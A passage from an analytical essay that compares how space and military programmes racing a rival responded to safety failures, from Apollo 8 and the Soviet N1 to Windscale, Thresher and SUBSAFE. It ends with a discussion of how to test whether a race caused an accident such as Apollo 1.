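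In August 1968, George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending the first crewed Saturn V into orbit round the Moon. The lunar module was late, so the mission would have to fly without it, and a lunar flight would make better use of the time than another trip round the Earth. American officials also knew that the Soviets might soon send a crew round the Moon, though historians disagree about how much this influenced them. NASA committed to the plan only after Apollo 7 had tested the redesigned capsule with a crew in October. Apollo 8 left on 21 December, circled the Moon ten times and returned safely on 27 December.

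NASA had found and repaired the known faults before it put anyone on the rocket, so Apollo 8 was not strictly a case of pressing on. The flight was still a gamble, because it depended on a single engine to leave lunar orbit and had no lunar module to serve as a lifeboat, as Apollo 13 did in 1970. Its success doesn't show that the danger was small, since one safe flight does little to lower an estimate of risk.

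The Soviet Union's Zond spacecraft could carry two cosmonauts round the Moon but not into lunar orbit. In September 1968, Zond 5 carried tortoises round the Moon and brought them back alive, although a guidance failure forced it into a steep descent and it came down in the Indian Ocean. In November, Zond 6 lost cabin pressure on the way home and crashed after its parachute failed, which would have killed a crew.

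The Moon would next be in the right position for a Soviet launch in early December, about two weeks before Apollo 8. The Soviets had just lost a spacecraft to two separate faults and had a few weeks to repair both. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon* describes them as having come "tantalizingly close" to sending a cosmonaut round the Moon, which was true of the timing. They kept their cosmonauts on the ground, and Apollo 8 made the first crewed flight round the Moon.

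Zond 7 flew around the Moon successfully in August 1969, after the Americans had landed there, and no cosmonaut ever flew on a Zond. The Soviets lost money and prestige by pausing. But they had no safe flight available in December 1968, so they gave up a chance of winning with a spacecraft that might well have killed its crew. The two sides chose differently at least partly because the Americans had explained their failures and the Soviets had not had time to.

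### The N1 and the missing test stand

To land on the Moon, the Soviets needed the N1, a rocket about as large as the Saturn V, with 30 engines in its first stage. Its designers decided not to build a stand for firing the whole stage on the ground. A stand would have taken money and time, and the Soviets had started their landing programme three years after the Americans. Most of the engines could be fired only once, so engineers fired samples from each batch and installed the rest untested. Sampling could reveal a badly made batch, but not how 30 engines would affect one another when running together. NASA fired complete Saturn V first stages on the ground before they flew.

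All four N1 launches failed while the first stage was still burning. In February 1969, a fire broke out at the base of the rocket, and the control system shut down every engine about a minute into the flight. On 3 July 1969, according to Invention & Technology, a stray bolt got into the oxygen pump of one engine, which exploded and damaged its neighbours. The control system again cut off the engines, and the fully fuelled rocket fell back onto the launch complex. The third N1 began to roll uncontrollably in June 1971 and broke apart. The fourth, in November 1972, flew for 107 seconds and exploded shortly before it was due to drop its first stage.

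Because the programme left out the test stand, each launch served as the test that engineers had not done on the ground, and each one destroyed a rocket. The second launch also wrecked a launch pad, and almost two years passed before the third.

The decision not to build the test stand was easier to defend in the mid-1960s. The Soviets had started three years late and may have had no chance of winning without a short cut, and building the stand could have made it impossible for them to land before the Americans. That defence no longer held after Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, 17 days after the second failure. The Soviets had lost the race to land first and had time to change their approach, yet they launched two more rockets without firing a complete first stage on the ground. Soviet leaders halted the programme in 1974, when engineers had prepared improved engines that could be tested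 and then flown.

### Artemis and China

The United States is again racing a rival to the Moon. China plans to land astronauts there by 2030, and NASA wants its Artemis programme to return Americans first. Artemis I sent an uncrewed Orion capsule round the Moon in late 2022. Charred material broke away from the capsule's heat shield in more than 100 places during its return to Earth.

NASA spent about two years investigating. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen again and then made its final descent, a technique that lets it land more precisely. Engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the heat shield between the two periods of strongest heating and cracked the charred layer. Cabin temperatures had stayed safe throughout.

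By then, NASA had attached a heat shield of the same material to the Orion capsule for Artemis II, the first crewed flight. In December 2024, it announced that it would keep that heat shield but change Orion's re-entry path so that the capsule would spend less time in the conditions that had caused the damage. Replacing the heat shield would have taken much longer. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield expert, objected that NASA did not understand the problem well enough to rely on the new path.

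When officials announced the decision, NASA's head, Bill Nelson, said the landing he then expected in 2027 would still come well before China's target date. He was defending the timetable, while NASA based its case for the heat shield itself on tests and analysis. The race could still have influenced the decision, since a tight timetable makes any solution that avoids a long delay more attractive.

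Artemis II carried four astronauts round the Moon and returned them safely in April 2026, more than three years after the earlier flight on which the heat shield was damaged. The heat shield investigation accounts for only part of that time, because NASA also had to fix other systems, including life support. As with Apollo 8, one safe return is only weak evidence that the risk was small.

About five weeks before the launch, NASA's new head, Jared Isaacman, had changed the plan for the next mission, Artemis III. Its crew would practise docking with a lunar lander in Earth orbit in 2027 instead of attempting a landing, which would follow in 2028. Isaacman cited competition with a rival power as a reason to move faster, but he added a test because he thought flying more often in smaller steps would get NASA to the Moon sooner. Like von Braun's team in 1961, he put a rehearsal before the main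 flight, though this one would carry a crew.

The table sets out the cases in order, with Soyuz 1 divided into the decision to launch and the pause that followed.

| Case | Failure | Choice | What the developer knew about its rival | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-16, 1960 | Leak, burst seals and electrical faults | Repaired the missile while it was fuelled | The United States had its own long-range missiles | More than 3 months, caused by the explosion | At least 92 people died |
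| Mercury-Redstone, 1961 | Rocket too powerful | Added an uncrewed test | Two of three Soviet test spacecraft had failed | 6 weeks at most, possibly none | Gagarin flew first; Shepard flew safely |
| Apollo fire, 1967 | Fire killed three astronauts | Halted crewed flights and redesigned the capsule | A Soviet landing was unlikely before 1970 | 20 months to the next crewed flight | First landing, July 1969 |
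| Soyuz 1 launch, 1967 | Three troubled uncrewed flights | Launched a cosmonaut | American crews were grounded | None | Komarov died |
| After Soyuz 1, 1967 | Parachutes failed | Halted crewed flights and redesigned the container | American crews were still grounded | 18 months to the next crewed flight | Crew transfer succeeded, January 1969 |
| Apollo 8, 1968 | Shaking and engine failures on Apollo 6 | Made repairs, then launched a crew without another uncrewed test | A Soviet crew might soon fly round the Moon | None | First crew to orbit the Moon |
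| Zond, 1968 | Guidance, cabin pressure and parachute failures | Kept crews off | Apollo 8 was due in December | Never flew a crew | Lost the first; no deaths in flight |
| N1, 1969–72 | Four failed launches | Kept launching without firing a whole first stage on the ground | Apollo was ahead, and landed after the second failure | Almost 2 years after the second failure | Programme halted in 1974 |
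| Artemis II, 2026 | Heat-shield damage on Artemis I | Investigated, kept the design and changed the return path | China planned to land by 2030 | More than 3 years between flights, partly for other reasons | Crew returned safely |

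## What happened when military programmes paused or pressed on?

The space race mostly endangered people who worked for the space programmes. Military programmes have also endangered outsiders, from families living near a reactor to, in one case, everyone on Earth. Secrecy usually kept those outsiders from knowing about the danger or objecting to it.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley, California, whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to fuse. If a bomb made the air so hot that fusion produced heat faster than the air lost it, the reaction might spread around the planet.

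Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run Los Alamos, took a train to consult Arthur Compton, who had warned that June of German bombs by 1943. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) relates that the two men met at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and decided they needed more experiments to rule out the danger from their own bomb. They did not stop work on it and, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, meant to calculate the risk while the project went ahead.

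Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, soon found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", he told Horgan in a 1991 interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Emil Konopinski then studied the problem more thoroughly at Los Alamos. He, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after Trinity, the first bomb test.

The report compares how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men assumed that practically every sufficiently hard collision would lead to fusion, and that each fusion would release the most energy possible. The air would lose energy because electrons in very hot air give off X-rays, which pass through the surrounding air and carry the energy away.

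The report calls the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a detailed walk-through of the calculation, explains that losses are thousands of times greater than gains at the lower temperatures considered. The ratio falls as the air gets hotter, but never below 1.6, which it reaches only at billions of degrees. To sustain a reaction, a bomb would also have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature. The Trinity bomb was about a hundred million times too weak to do this.

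The 1946 report still called further work "highly desirable" because its argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data. Physicists at Oak Ridge collected the data in the early 1950s, using an accelerator built for the purpose. Wiescher and Langanke write that nitrogen proved less likely to fuse than the report had assumed.

The story of Compton's threshold is much less well supported. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported in a magazine interview that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a figure. The 1946 report contains no probability, and a safety factor of 1.6 can't be converted into one.

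Bethe maintained that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. But Kent found no sign that Compton ever corrected her, although he had every reason to if she had misquoted him, and concluded that Compton probably did say it. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up, and said that it was far too high. Accounts also differ on the figure, which Horgan gives as one in three million, about nine times smaller.

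If the threshold was real, it allowed a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, or about 7,000 expected deaths in a 1945 world population of about 2.3 billion. The Second World War killed more people than that on an average day, so someone who counted only people then alive could have accepted the risk for a bomb that would shorten the war by a day. Counting future generations would make the threshold far too lenient. Kent also objects to leaving such decisions to the personal standards of whichever scientists the people in charge happen to consult.

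Germany, the original rival, had surrendered in May 1945, before the test on 16 July. The reason for haste was now the Potsdam conference. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) points out that if the test had been delayed, President Truman would have begun negotiating there without knowing whether he had a working bomb. If the physicists had still been seriously worried that July, fear of a German bomb would have been no reason to go ahead.

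People sometimes say, as an OpenAI researcher did in 2026, that the scientists in this story gambled with the world because they were in a race. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* replies that the physicists had settled the question before the test. Wiescher and Langanke are more cautious, since without measurements nobody could call ignition strictly impossible. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain it would not happen.

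Only a detonation could ignite the atmosphere, and the first was three years away when Teller raised the alarm in 1942. The physicists had time to study the danger while work on the bomb's design and fuel went ahead, so continuing was reasonable even for someone who took the danger very seriously.

### Two deaths from one plutonium core

The physicists at Los Alamos took less care over a smaller danger. To design a bomb, they had to know how much plutonium or uranium would go critical, or sustain a chain reaction. They found out by bringing pieces together, or surrounding them with material that reflected neutrons back, until the pieces were almost critical, and they did much of this by hand.

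There were two warnings in 1945 before anyone died. In February, a uranium assembly released far more energy than the experimenters intended, and its blocks blistered and swelled. On 6 June, water leaked into a box of enriched uranium and started a chain reaction that gave people nearby a non-lethal dose of radiation. According to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021), the laboratory was using the same uranium again three days later.

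On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night, stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere, when he dropped one onto it. He quickly pushed the brick off but died of radiation sickness in September. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was showing a colleague how to bring the same plutonium close to criticality, using a screwdriver to hold up one edge of a beryllium shell. The shell slipped, exposing him and seven other people to radiation, and he died nine days later.

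Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, reports that after Daghlian's death the laboratory banned people from doing hazardous experiments alone. A physicist quoted in *Critical Assemblies* (2021) remembered that Daghlian had broken the rules by working alone. If so, the laboratory's main response to the accident was to repeat a rule that had failed to prevent it. Paxton (1978), in *Thirty Years at Pajarito Canyon Site*, adds that people continued to assemble "urgently required" experiments by hand.

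After Slotin's accident, the laboratory's deputy director suspended all hand assembly until the work could be done by remote control. The pause lasted almost eleven months, ending when a new building opened in April 1947 with its control room a quarter of a mile away.

*Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* defends the experimenters by recalling that thousands of troops were dying every day in 1945. This helps explain the risks they took in February and June, but not the two deaths, because Japan had announced its surrender about a week before Daghlian's accident. The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016) points out that by 1946 nobody needed the speed that working by hand allowed. The laboratory had a deadline that spring because it was preparing bombs for tests in the Pacific, but Slotin's experiment was a demonstration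 for a colleague, which he had offered to do "in about two minutes" because the plutonium happened to be there.

Wartime habits persisted after the war. The first accident was also easy to blame on its circumstances, since Daghlian had been working alone at night with slippery bricks, and the ban on working alone addressed that explanation. Slotin's accident could not be blamed on inexperience or solitude, because he led the group and was working in the afternoon in a room full of observers. Both accidents happened while someone was handling the assembly by hand.

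Raemer Schreiber, who was in the room, wrote a report a week after the accident, which Malenfant reprints. He thought new rules alone would not prevent more accidents, because Slotin had nominally complied with the existing ones. He proposed sending each plan to several people, any one of whom could veto it, and moving people to other work once they stopped being nervous. He warned that remote control could make matters worse. Slotin had ended the reaction by flipping the shell away, and a remote machine without an equally fast safety device might have let the reaction become a real explosion.

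The benefits of the pause eventually made up for the delay. Working by remote control from a safe distance, experimenters could do things they had never dared to do by hand. Paxton recounts that from 1953 they used a machine called Lady Godiva to produce about a thousand deliberate bursts of radiation for research. Two of those bursts were larger than intended, and the second wrecked the machine. Paxton counts six other unintended bursts on the site's machines in which remote control protected the staff.

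### The Windscale fire

Britain lost access to American nuclear research after the war and built two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, to make plutonium for its own bomb. Each was a huge block of graphite with channels for uranium fuel. Fans cooled it by blowing air through the channels and up a tall chimney.

In 1954, the British government decided to build a hydrogen bomb as well. The United States and the Soviet Union were well ahead, so Britain had no chance of being first. Its deadline came from talk of an international ban on nuclear tests, which might take effect before Britain had a working design. Ministers also hoped that a successful test would persuade the Americans to share their nuclear secrets again.

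The new programme needed tritium, a form of hydrogen that the Windscale reactors were not designed to make. Operators produced it by loading the reactors with cartridges of a lithium-magnesium alloy, which burns easily. The cartridges absorbed neutrons that the chain reaction needed, so engineers compensated with slightly enriched uranium fuel. Later cartridges held more alloy and had less protective casing.

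The graphite was also a hazard, because neutrons knock its atoms out of place, storing energy that can later escape as heat. After an unexpected release in 1952, operators began periodically shutting down each reactor and gently warming the graphite to release the energy in a controlled way. Each treatment interrupted production, and the operators had lengthened the interval before the treatment that began on 7 October 1957.

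They had several warnings. Some earlier treatments had failed to release the energy stored in pockets of the graphite. The thermometers were placed for normal running, not for this procedure, and the operators had no detailed manual for it. Radioactive material from damaged fuel had already escaped up the chimney.

On 8 October, the operators thought the graphite was cooling too soon and heated it again. Two days later, they found fuel burning inside the reactor. Carbon dioxide failed to put the fire out. On the 11th, they pumped in water, despite the risk of an explosion, and shut off the air. The fire went out. The authorities banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. The contamination would have been worse without the chimney filters, which the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding during construction, at considerable expense. A later estimate put the eventual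 number of cancers at about 240.

William Penney, who led the official inquiry, blamed the second heating, which he thought the operators had applied too soon and too fast. He suspected that a can of uranium had burst and caught fire. Others have suspected a lithium and magnesium cartridge, and the cause remains unsettled. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, published only a summary, partly because he feared that the full report would spoil his chances of an agreement with the Americans.

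Britain never restarted either reactor, although only one had burned, but its bomb programme hardly slowed. Other reactors were already making plutonium, and on 8 November 1957, four weeks after the fire, Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. The United States agreed to share its nuclear secrets in July 1958, and a moratorium on tests began that autumn.

So Britain met its deadline, but that doesn't justify the way it ran the reactors. Better thermometers, a proper manual and more frequent treatments would have taken little time in a programme that lasted years. No rival was about to overtake Britain either. Britain hurried partly because it expected a pause, and anyone who expects a ban has a reason to finish before it begins.

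### K-19

In November 1960, the American submarine George Washington set out on its first patrol with 16 nuclear missiles that it could fire underwater. That same month, the Soviet navy accepted K-19, its first nuclear-powered submarine with ballistic missiles. K-19 carried three and had to surface to fire them. The Soviets were therefore behind an actual rival, and launching K-19 earlier could not have closed the gap.

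The shipyard had built K-19 in a hurry. Fires and other accidents killed several workers, and during testing the crew mistakenly bent a reactor control rod. The submarine went to sea without a backup system for cooling its two reactors.

On 4 July 1961, during an exercise in the North Atlantic, a leak drained the cooling system of one reactor. The chain reaction stopped, but nuclear fuel goes on producing heat long afterwards, so the temperature kept rising. The captain, Nikolai Zateyev, had his men weld a makeshift cooling system inside the radioactive compartment. The system worked, but eight of the men died within three weeks, and more of the crew died later.

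Accounts differ on whether careless welding or excessive pressure on the pipes during a test caused the leak. Either way, the fault dated from before K-19 entered service, and the lack of a backup turned it into a disaster.

K-19 was out of service for more than two years while the yard replaced its reactors, but Soviet shipyards kept delivering submarines of the same class. By hurrying, the navy had gained about eight months with a submarine inferior to its rival's. In 1972, a fire on board K-19 killed another 28 men.

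### Thresher and SUBSAFE

The American submarine Thresher, the first of a new class that could dive deeper than its predecessors, sank off Cape Cod on 10 April 1963. It was making a test dive after months in a shipyard. All 129 people on board died.

The Navy's court of inquiry thought a pipe joint had probably failed in the engine room, spraying seawater onto electrical equipment and shutting down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably formed in the air lines and blocked them. Some later analysts, relying on underwater sound recordings, think an electrical fault stopped the reactor first and the flooding came later.

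The Navy had good reason to worry about the joints. Thresher had about 3,000 of the suspect type, sealed with silver alloy instead of welded. During its stay in the yard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new method, and about 14% fell below standard. The yard did not test the rest because that would have delayed the submarine's return to sea. If the sample was typical, Thresher sailed with about 400 substandard joints.

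After the loss, the Navy limited how deep its submarines could dive, and in June 1963 it set up a programme called SUBSAFE. The programme deliberately aims only to keep the sea out and to make sure that a flooding submarine can get back to the surface.

1. Engineers draw a boundary around every part whose failure could let in water or prevent recovery, such as hull fittings, seawater pipes and the system for emptying the ballast tanks.
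2. For each part inside the boundary, the builder must produce what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning records of materials, measurements and tests that someone else can check. A supervisor's assurance that the work was good doesn't count.
3. The Navy certifies the submarine only when those records are complete. Until then, it may not dive to its full depth.
4. Anyone who later opens up a part inside the boundary, even to replace a valve, must document the work and have the part certified again.
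5. Auditors check shipyards and submarines regularly. The engineers who set the technical standards don't answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule.

The fourth rule deals with the danger that repairs will gradually make a safe submarine unsafe. The fifth protects engineers from the kind of pressure that cut short the tests on Thresher.

SUBSAFE delayed several submarines already under construction. Gato, from the same class as Thresher, was launched in May 1964 but did not enter service until January 1968, partly because builders also lengthened its hull. Existing submarines, including those that carried nuclear missiles, stayed at sea under the depth limits. The United States kept its lead while it paused deep diving. By 1967, the Navy had 41 missile submarines, and the Soviets were just finishing their first with 16 missiles.

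From 1915 to 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. In the six decades after SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, began, it lost one, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. The Navy had not certified Scorpion. It had put off the full safety work to get the submarine back to sea sooner, though nobody knows whether that work would have saved it.

This comparison slightly overstates SUBSAFE's benefit, because many of the 16 losses involved primitive early submarines. Starting after the Second World War is fairer. The Navy lost three submarines in the 18 years up to and including Thresher, and at that rate it would have lost about ten more in the next 60 years, but it lost only one. Better designs and training must account for some of the improvement, but the Soviet Union and Russia also had newer designs, and at least four of their nuclear submarines sank between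 1970 and 2000.

### Corona

Corona was a secret CIA and US Air Force programme to photograph the Soviet Union from space and drop the film back to Earth in a capsule. It flew under the cover name Discoverer, supposedly as a scientific project. Between February 1959 and June 1960, the programme made twelve flights in a row without recovering a capsule.

The failures had many causes. Some rockets did not reach orbit. A timing error brought one capsule down near the Arctic island of Spitsbergen instead of Hawaii. Film became brittle and snapped in the vacuum of space, so engineers changed to a tougher polyester base. On another flight the camera worked, but the small rockets meant to steady the capsule by spinning it failed, so engineers replaced them with gas jets.

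The next flight with a working rocket, Discoverer 13, returned a capsule without film on 11 August 1960. A week later, Discoverer 14 sent back photographs covering more Soviet territory than all earlier flights by American U-2 spy planes combined.

Continuing Corona was defensible for two reasons. First, a failed flight endangered almost nobody. The rockets carried no crew and flew out over the Pacific, and safety officers could destroy one that went off course. In the break-even formula, if the developer's own danger is zero whether it pauses or continues, v* is at least 1. Continuing is then the better choice for anyone who prefers winning to losing, even slightly, as long as funding lasts.

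Second, each flight could reveal a fault that the previous one had hidden. Engineers couldn't learn that a camera's film would snap in orbit until a rocket got it there, and they couldn't learn whether the capsule would spin properly until the camera had finished its work. Ground tests in vacuum chambers helped, but they couldn't reproduce the whole sequence. The engineers of the Soviet N1, by contrast, could have found many of its faults on the ground.

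Three times between August 1959 and June 1960, the Corona team waited about eleven weeks between flights while engineers worked on what had gone wrong. Much of the programme was therefore, strictly speaking, a series of short pauses for repairs.

Delay also did harm. After the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, the Americans stopped flying over the Soviet Union, and until Corona worked they had little means of settling the dispute over the missile gap. Hurrying Corona supplied the evidence that other programmes needed to judge whether their own haste was justified.

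### Whose risk, which fault and how much stopped?

The table uses the same headings as the one for the space programmes.

| Case | Failure or warning | Choice | Rival | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942–45 | Teller's question about nitrogen fusion | Continued while physicists calculated the risk | Germany, until its defeat | None | Test went ahead safely |
| Daghlian, 1945 | Dropped brick started a chain reaction | Banned working alone | Japan had announced its surrender | None for urgent work | Slotin's accident nine months later |
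| Slotin, 1946 | Shell slipped | Stopped hand assembly | No rival had a bomb | Almost 11 months | Remote control became standard |
| Windscale, 1957 | Poor instruments, uneven heating and earlier leaks | Kept producing, with longer gaps between treatments | Two superpowers far ahead; a test ban expected | None before the fire | Both reactors closed; bomb tested on time |
| K-19, 1961 | Accidents and damage during construction and testing | Put the submarine into service | The United States had a better submarine on patrol | More than 2 years, caused by the accident | Eight men died within weeks, others later |
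| Thresher, 1963 | Substandard joints, then the loss of the submarine | Stopped testing joints; after the loss, limited diving and set up SUBSAFE | Soviet missile submarines were behind | Years for some new submarines | One submarine lost in the next six decades |
| Corona, 1959–60 | Twelve flights without a recovered capsule | Repaired faults and kept flying | Soviet missile strength unknown | Gaps of about 11 weeks | First photographs, August 1960 |

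The people who made the decisions seldom bore most of the risk. Slotin is the clearest exception, and even he exposed seven others. The sailors on K-19 and Thresher had to trust shipyards whose records they could not inspect. The farmers around Windscale had no say in how much tritium Britain needed, and if the atmosphere had been at risk in 1945, everyone alive would have been exposed to a danger they had no say in. Corona is the easiest case to defend, largely because its failures did very little harm beyond the money lost.

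The developers did not always need to understand a fault fully before acting on it. Nobody knows for certain why Thresher sank, but the Navy could still check every part that might let in seawater. Los Alamos knew the immediate cause of Daghlian's death, a brick he had dropped, and this led it to adopt too narrow a remedy. After an accident, identifying the exact cause may matter less than identifying what other accidents the same working practices could allow.

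None of these pauses stopped a whole programme. Los Alamos kept designing bombs while it built a remote laboratory, and American submarines kept patrolling at shallower depths. Even Britain, which permanently gave up both Windscale reactors, went on testing bombs. When somebody argues that a pause would let a rival win, it therefore helps to ask which activity has to stop. The United States lost little by pausing, partly because it was ahead both times, so its pauses are weaker evidence of how much a developer would lose by pausing when its rival is level with it.

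## How can one tell whether the race caused a failure?

Saying that a race caused a failure means that, without the rival, somebody would have decided differently and the failure would have been less likely. It could still have happened, because developers who aren't racing anyone have accidents too.

Anyone who claims that a race caused a failure has to show that the rival made a deadline earlier or harder to move, that the deadline led people to take a specific shortcut, and that the shortcut either created the fault or stopped anyone from finding it in time. Soviet crews plainly hurried before the R-16 explosion of 1960, but they were trying to finish in time for a national holiday. The explosion is therefore poor evidence about the effect of rivals, though it is good evidence about the effect of deadlines.

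If a causal chain has three links and each is 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only about 34%.

### Two tests

Social scientists who study single events use process tracing, which means looking for the evidence that each step of a supposed cause should have left. A true claim must pass a hoop test, so failing one almost rules the claim out, but passing adds little support. A smoking-gun test is one that a false claim is unlikely to pass, so passing it nearly proves the claim. Failing it weakens the claim only slightly, because most true claims fail it too.

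A rumour about the space shuttle Challenger shows how a hoop test works. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. President Ronald Reagan was due to give his State of the Union address that evening, and people said that the White House had pushed NASA to launch so that he could talk to the crew live during the speech. If so, somebody must have planned the broadcast. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, interviewed everyone who would have been involved, and they all said there was no such plan. NASA also never scheduled broadcasts with a crew in the first 48 hours of a flight.

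This test doesn't rule out a weaker version of the rumour, in which Reagan only wanted to mention the teacher with pride, because that version doesn't depend on a broadcast. But everyone who had a key role in the launch decision swore that nobody outside had pressured them, even though some of them might have been glad to share the blame. In *Selfishness Played a Role in the Shuttle Disaster*, an article critical of NASA, Peters wrote that his own sources believed the White House's denial.

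In December 2002, a few weeks before the shuttle Columbia's last launch, the manager of the International Space Station showed NASA's head a chart of ways managers had made up time to meet a launch date in February 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces the chart, and one entry includes the words "Reduced scope and testing". It is hard to see why anyone would have written that unless managers had cut tests to meet the deadline. However, the tests were of a new section of the station, not of the shuttle, so the chart shows that the deadline led to a shortcut, but not that it led to the accident.

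Bayes' rule can express the difference between the tests in numbers. Suppose an investigator initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. The chances of passing are invented.

| Test | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

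Many arguments about races rest on evidence that only passes a hoop test. There was a deadline, people were tired and the work was late, but this would be true of most large projects whether or not haste caused their accidents.

### Why did Apollo 1 burn?

The Apollo 204 Review Board, which NASA set up on the day of the fire, did not mention schedule pressure in any of its eleven findings, but some of them show signs of haste. The contractor delivered the capsule with 113 significant engineering changes still to be made. At 5:30 on the evening before the test, staff received a 209-page revision of the test procedure. The board thought the revision came too late for people to learn the procedure properly, but concluded that this had not contributed to the accident.

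The board knew the hardware as well as anyone, having taken the burned capsule apart piece by piece and compared it with a nearly identical one. But six of its eight members worked for NASA. In the summary of its report, the board worried that readers would take its description of the defects as "an indictment of the entire manned space flight program". Its harsh criticism of NASA's engineering makes the board more credible, though a NASA board may have found it easier to criticise wiring than the president's deadline.

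The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, in *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), blamed "overconfidence and complacency" after years of safe testing in pure oxygen. The committee relied heavily on the board's report and on witnesses from NASA and the contractor, who had not always been frank with it. NASA had not told the committee about a harsh 1965 review of the contractor's work, and when senators asked about it, officials at first claimed not to know of any such report. The committee also had its own reason to limit criticism of the deadline, which it still supported and called "essential to efficient management of the program".

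The best evidence that the deadline mattered is in a footnote to the committee's report. In November 1967, James Webb testified that the redesigned capsule used some knowledge that NASA had already had at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". This is close to conclusive evidence that the deadline led NASA to take a shortcut. However, Webb's example was the removal of flammable material, and he left it unclear whether NASA had known about this before the fire or learned it afterwards. He was also defending a long delay to Congress, which gave him a reason to stress how much the delay would improve safety.

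Gene Kranz, a flight director in Houston, was blunter when he spoke to his staff on the Monday after the fire: "We were too gung-ho about the schedule" (quoted in Mandel 2019, *Trial by Fire*). Kranz knew a lot about mission control, where the simulators didn't work and procedures changed daily. He knew much less about the capsule, and said he had no idea what the investigators would find. He was also trying to make his team more disciplined, and telling them that they were at fault helped him do that. The wording is best known from his 2000 memoir, so he may not have remembered it exactly.

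In the speech, Kranz said his team had been betting that the launch site in Florida would admit to a delay before they did. Each part of NASA was waiting for another to slip first. Such a contest within an organisation can keep an impossible deadline in place even without a foreign rival.

The timing of the main decisions also weakens the case for blaming the deadline. Smithsonian magazine's *Apollo's Worst Day* traces the use of pure oxygen to the design of the Mercury capsule, which began in 1959. Oxygen alone was lighter and simpler than a mixture of gases. After a test pilot passed out in 1960 because nitrogen had leaked into his oxygen supply, engineers decided to fill the cabin with pure oxygen on the ground as well. Kennedy did not set the Moon deadline until May 1961, so the deadline fails a hoop test as an explanation of the original choice.

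The contractor later wanted a mixture of gases for the larger Apollo capsule. NASA refused because of the weight, the complexity and the risk that a sudden loss of pressure would give the crew decompression sickness. It accepted a hatch that was slow to open because it feared that a quick one might open by accident in space. In both decisions NASA weighed one danger against another, and a programme with more time could easily have made the same mistakes.

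The deadline is more likely to have affected the flammable material in the cabin. In August 1966, Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, told engineers to remove it, but technicians at the launch site added more. In October, Hilliard Paige of General Electric warned Shea that the first fire in a spacecraft might well be fatal. Shea's deputy took seven weeks to look into the warning and blamed the delay on "our usual press of more significant problems". NASA had scheduled an inspection of the cabin for 29 January, two days after the fire. With more time, somebody might have removed the material before the test. But the deputy eventually answered that a new study had found the fire hazard to be low, which sounds more like overconfidence than haste.

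Even people inside NASA disagreed about the cause. Frank Borman, the astronaut on the review board, told Congress that it was oversight, not overconfidence. In his book *Murder on Pad 34*, the journalist Eric Bergaust accused NASA of putting speed above safety. NASA's official history, which is available on Apollo Explorer, responds to this charge by quoting Grissom's remark that the conquest of space was worth the risk of life. The response is weak because an astronaut's willingness to take risks has no bearing on whether his managers were rushing.

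The board never found out what started the fire. The most likely source is an electrical arc from damaged wiring, but nobody knows how the wiring was damaged, so nobody can trace the damage to a shortcut. The deadline probably made a fire somewhat more likely because it left less time to act on warnings. The evidence doesn't show that the deadline was the main cause, and there is even less evidence about the part played by competition with the Soviet Union.

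### The doomed cosmonaut

There are no such doubts in the best-known story about Soyuz 1, which Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony told in *Starman* (1998), a biography of Yuri Gagarin. They wrote that inspectors had listed 203 structural faults in the spacecraft before the flight, but that nobody dared to show the list to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. In their account, Vladimir Komarov expected to die but flew anyway, because Gagarin was his backup and would have had to take his place.

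The story depends largely on Venyamin Russayev, a former KGB officer who was recalling private conversations about thirty years later. The historian Asif Siddiqi, who wrote NASA's *Challenge to Apollo*, has questioned Russayev's reliability. *Starman* also describes American eavesdroppers hearing Komarov rage at the people who had sent him into space. In a transcript from the Russian archives that Siddiqi has quoted, Komarov calmly tells the ground that all is in order, although Soviet officials could have edited it.

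General Kamanin's journal is better evidence, because he wrote it at the time. A week before the launch he recorded only mild doubts, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone knew the flight would be fatal. Kamanin had an interest too. He often quarrelled with the engineers, so he had every reason to write down 203 faults if he had known of them.

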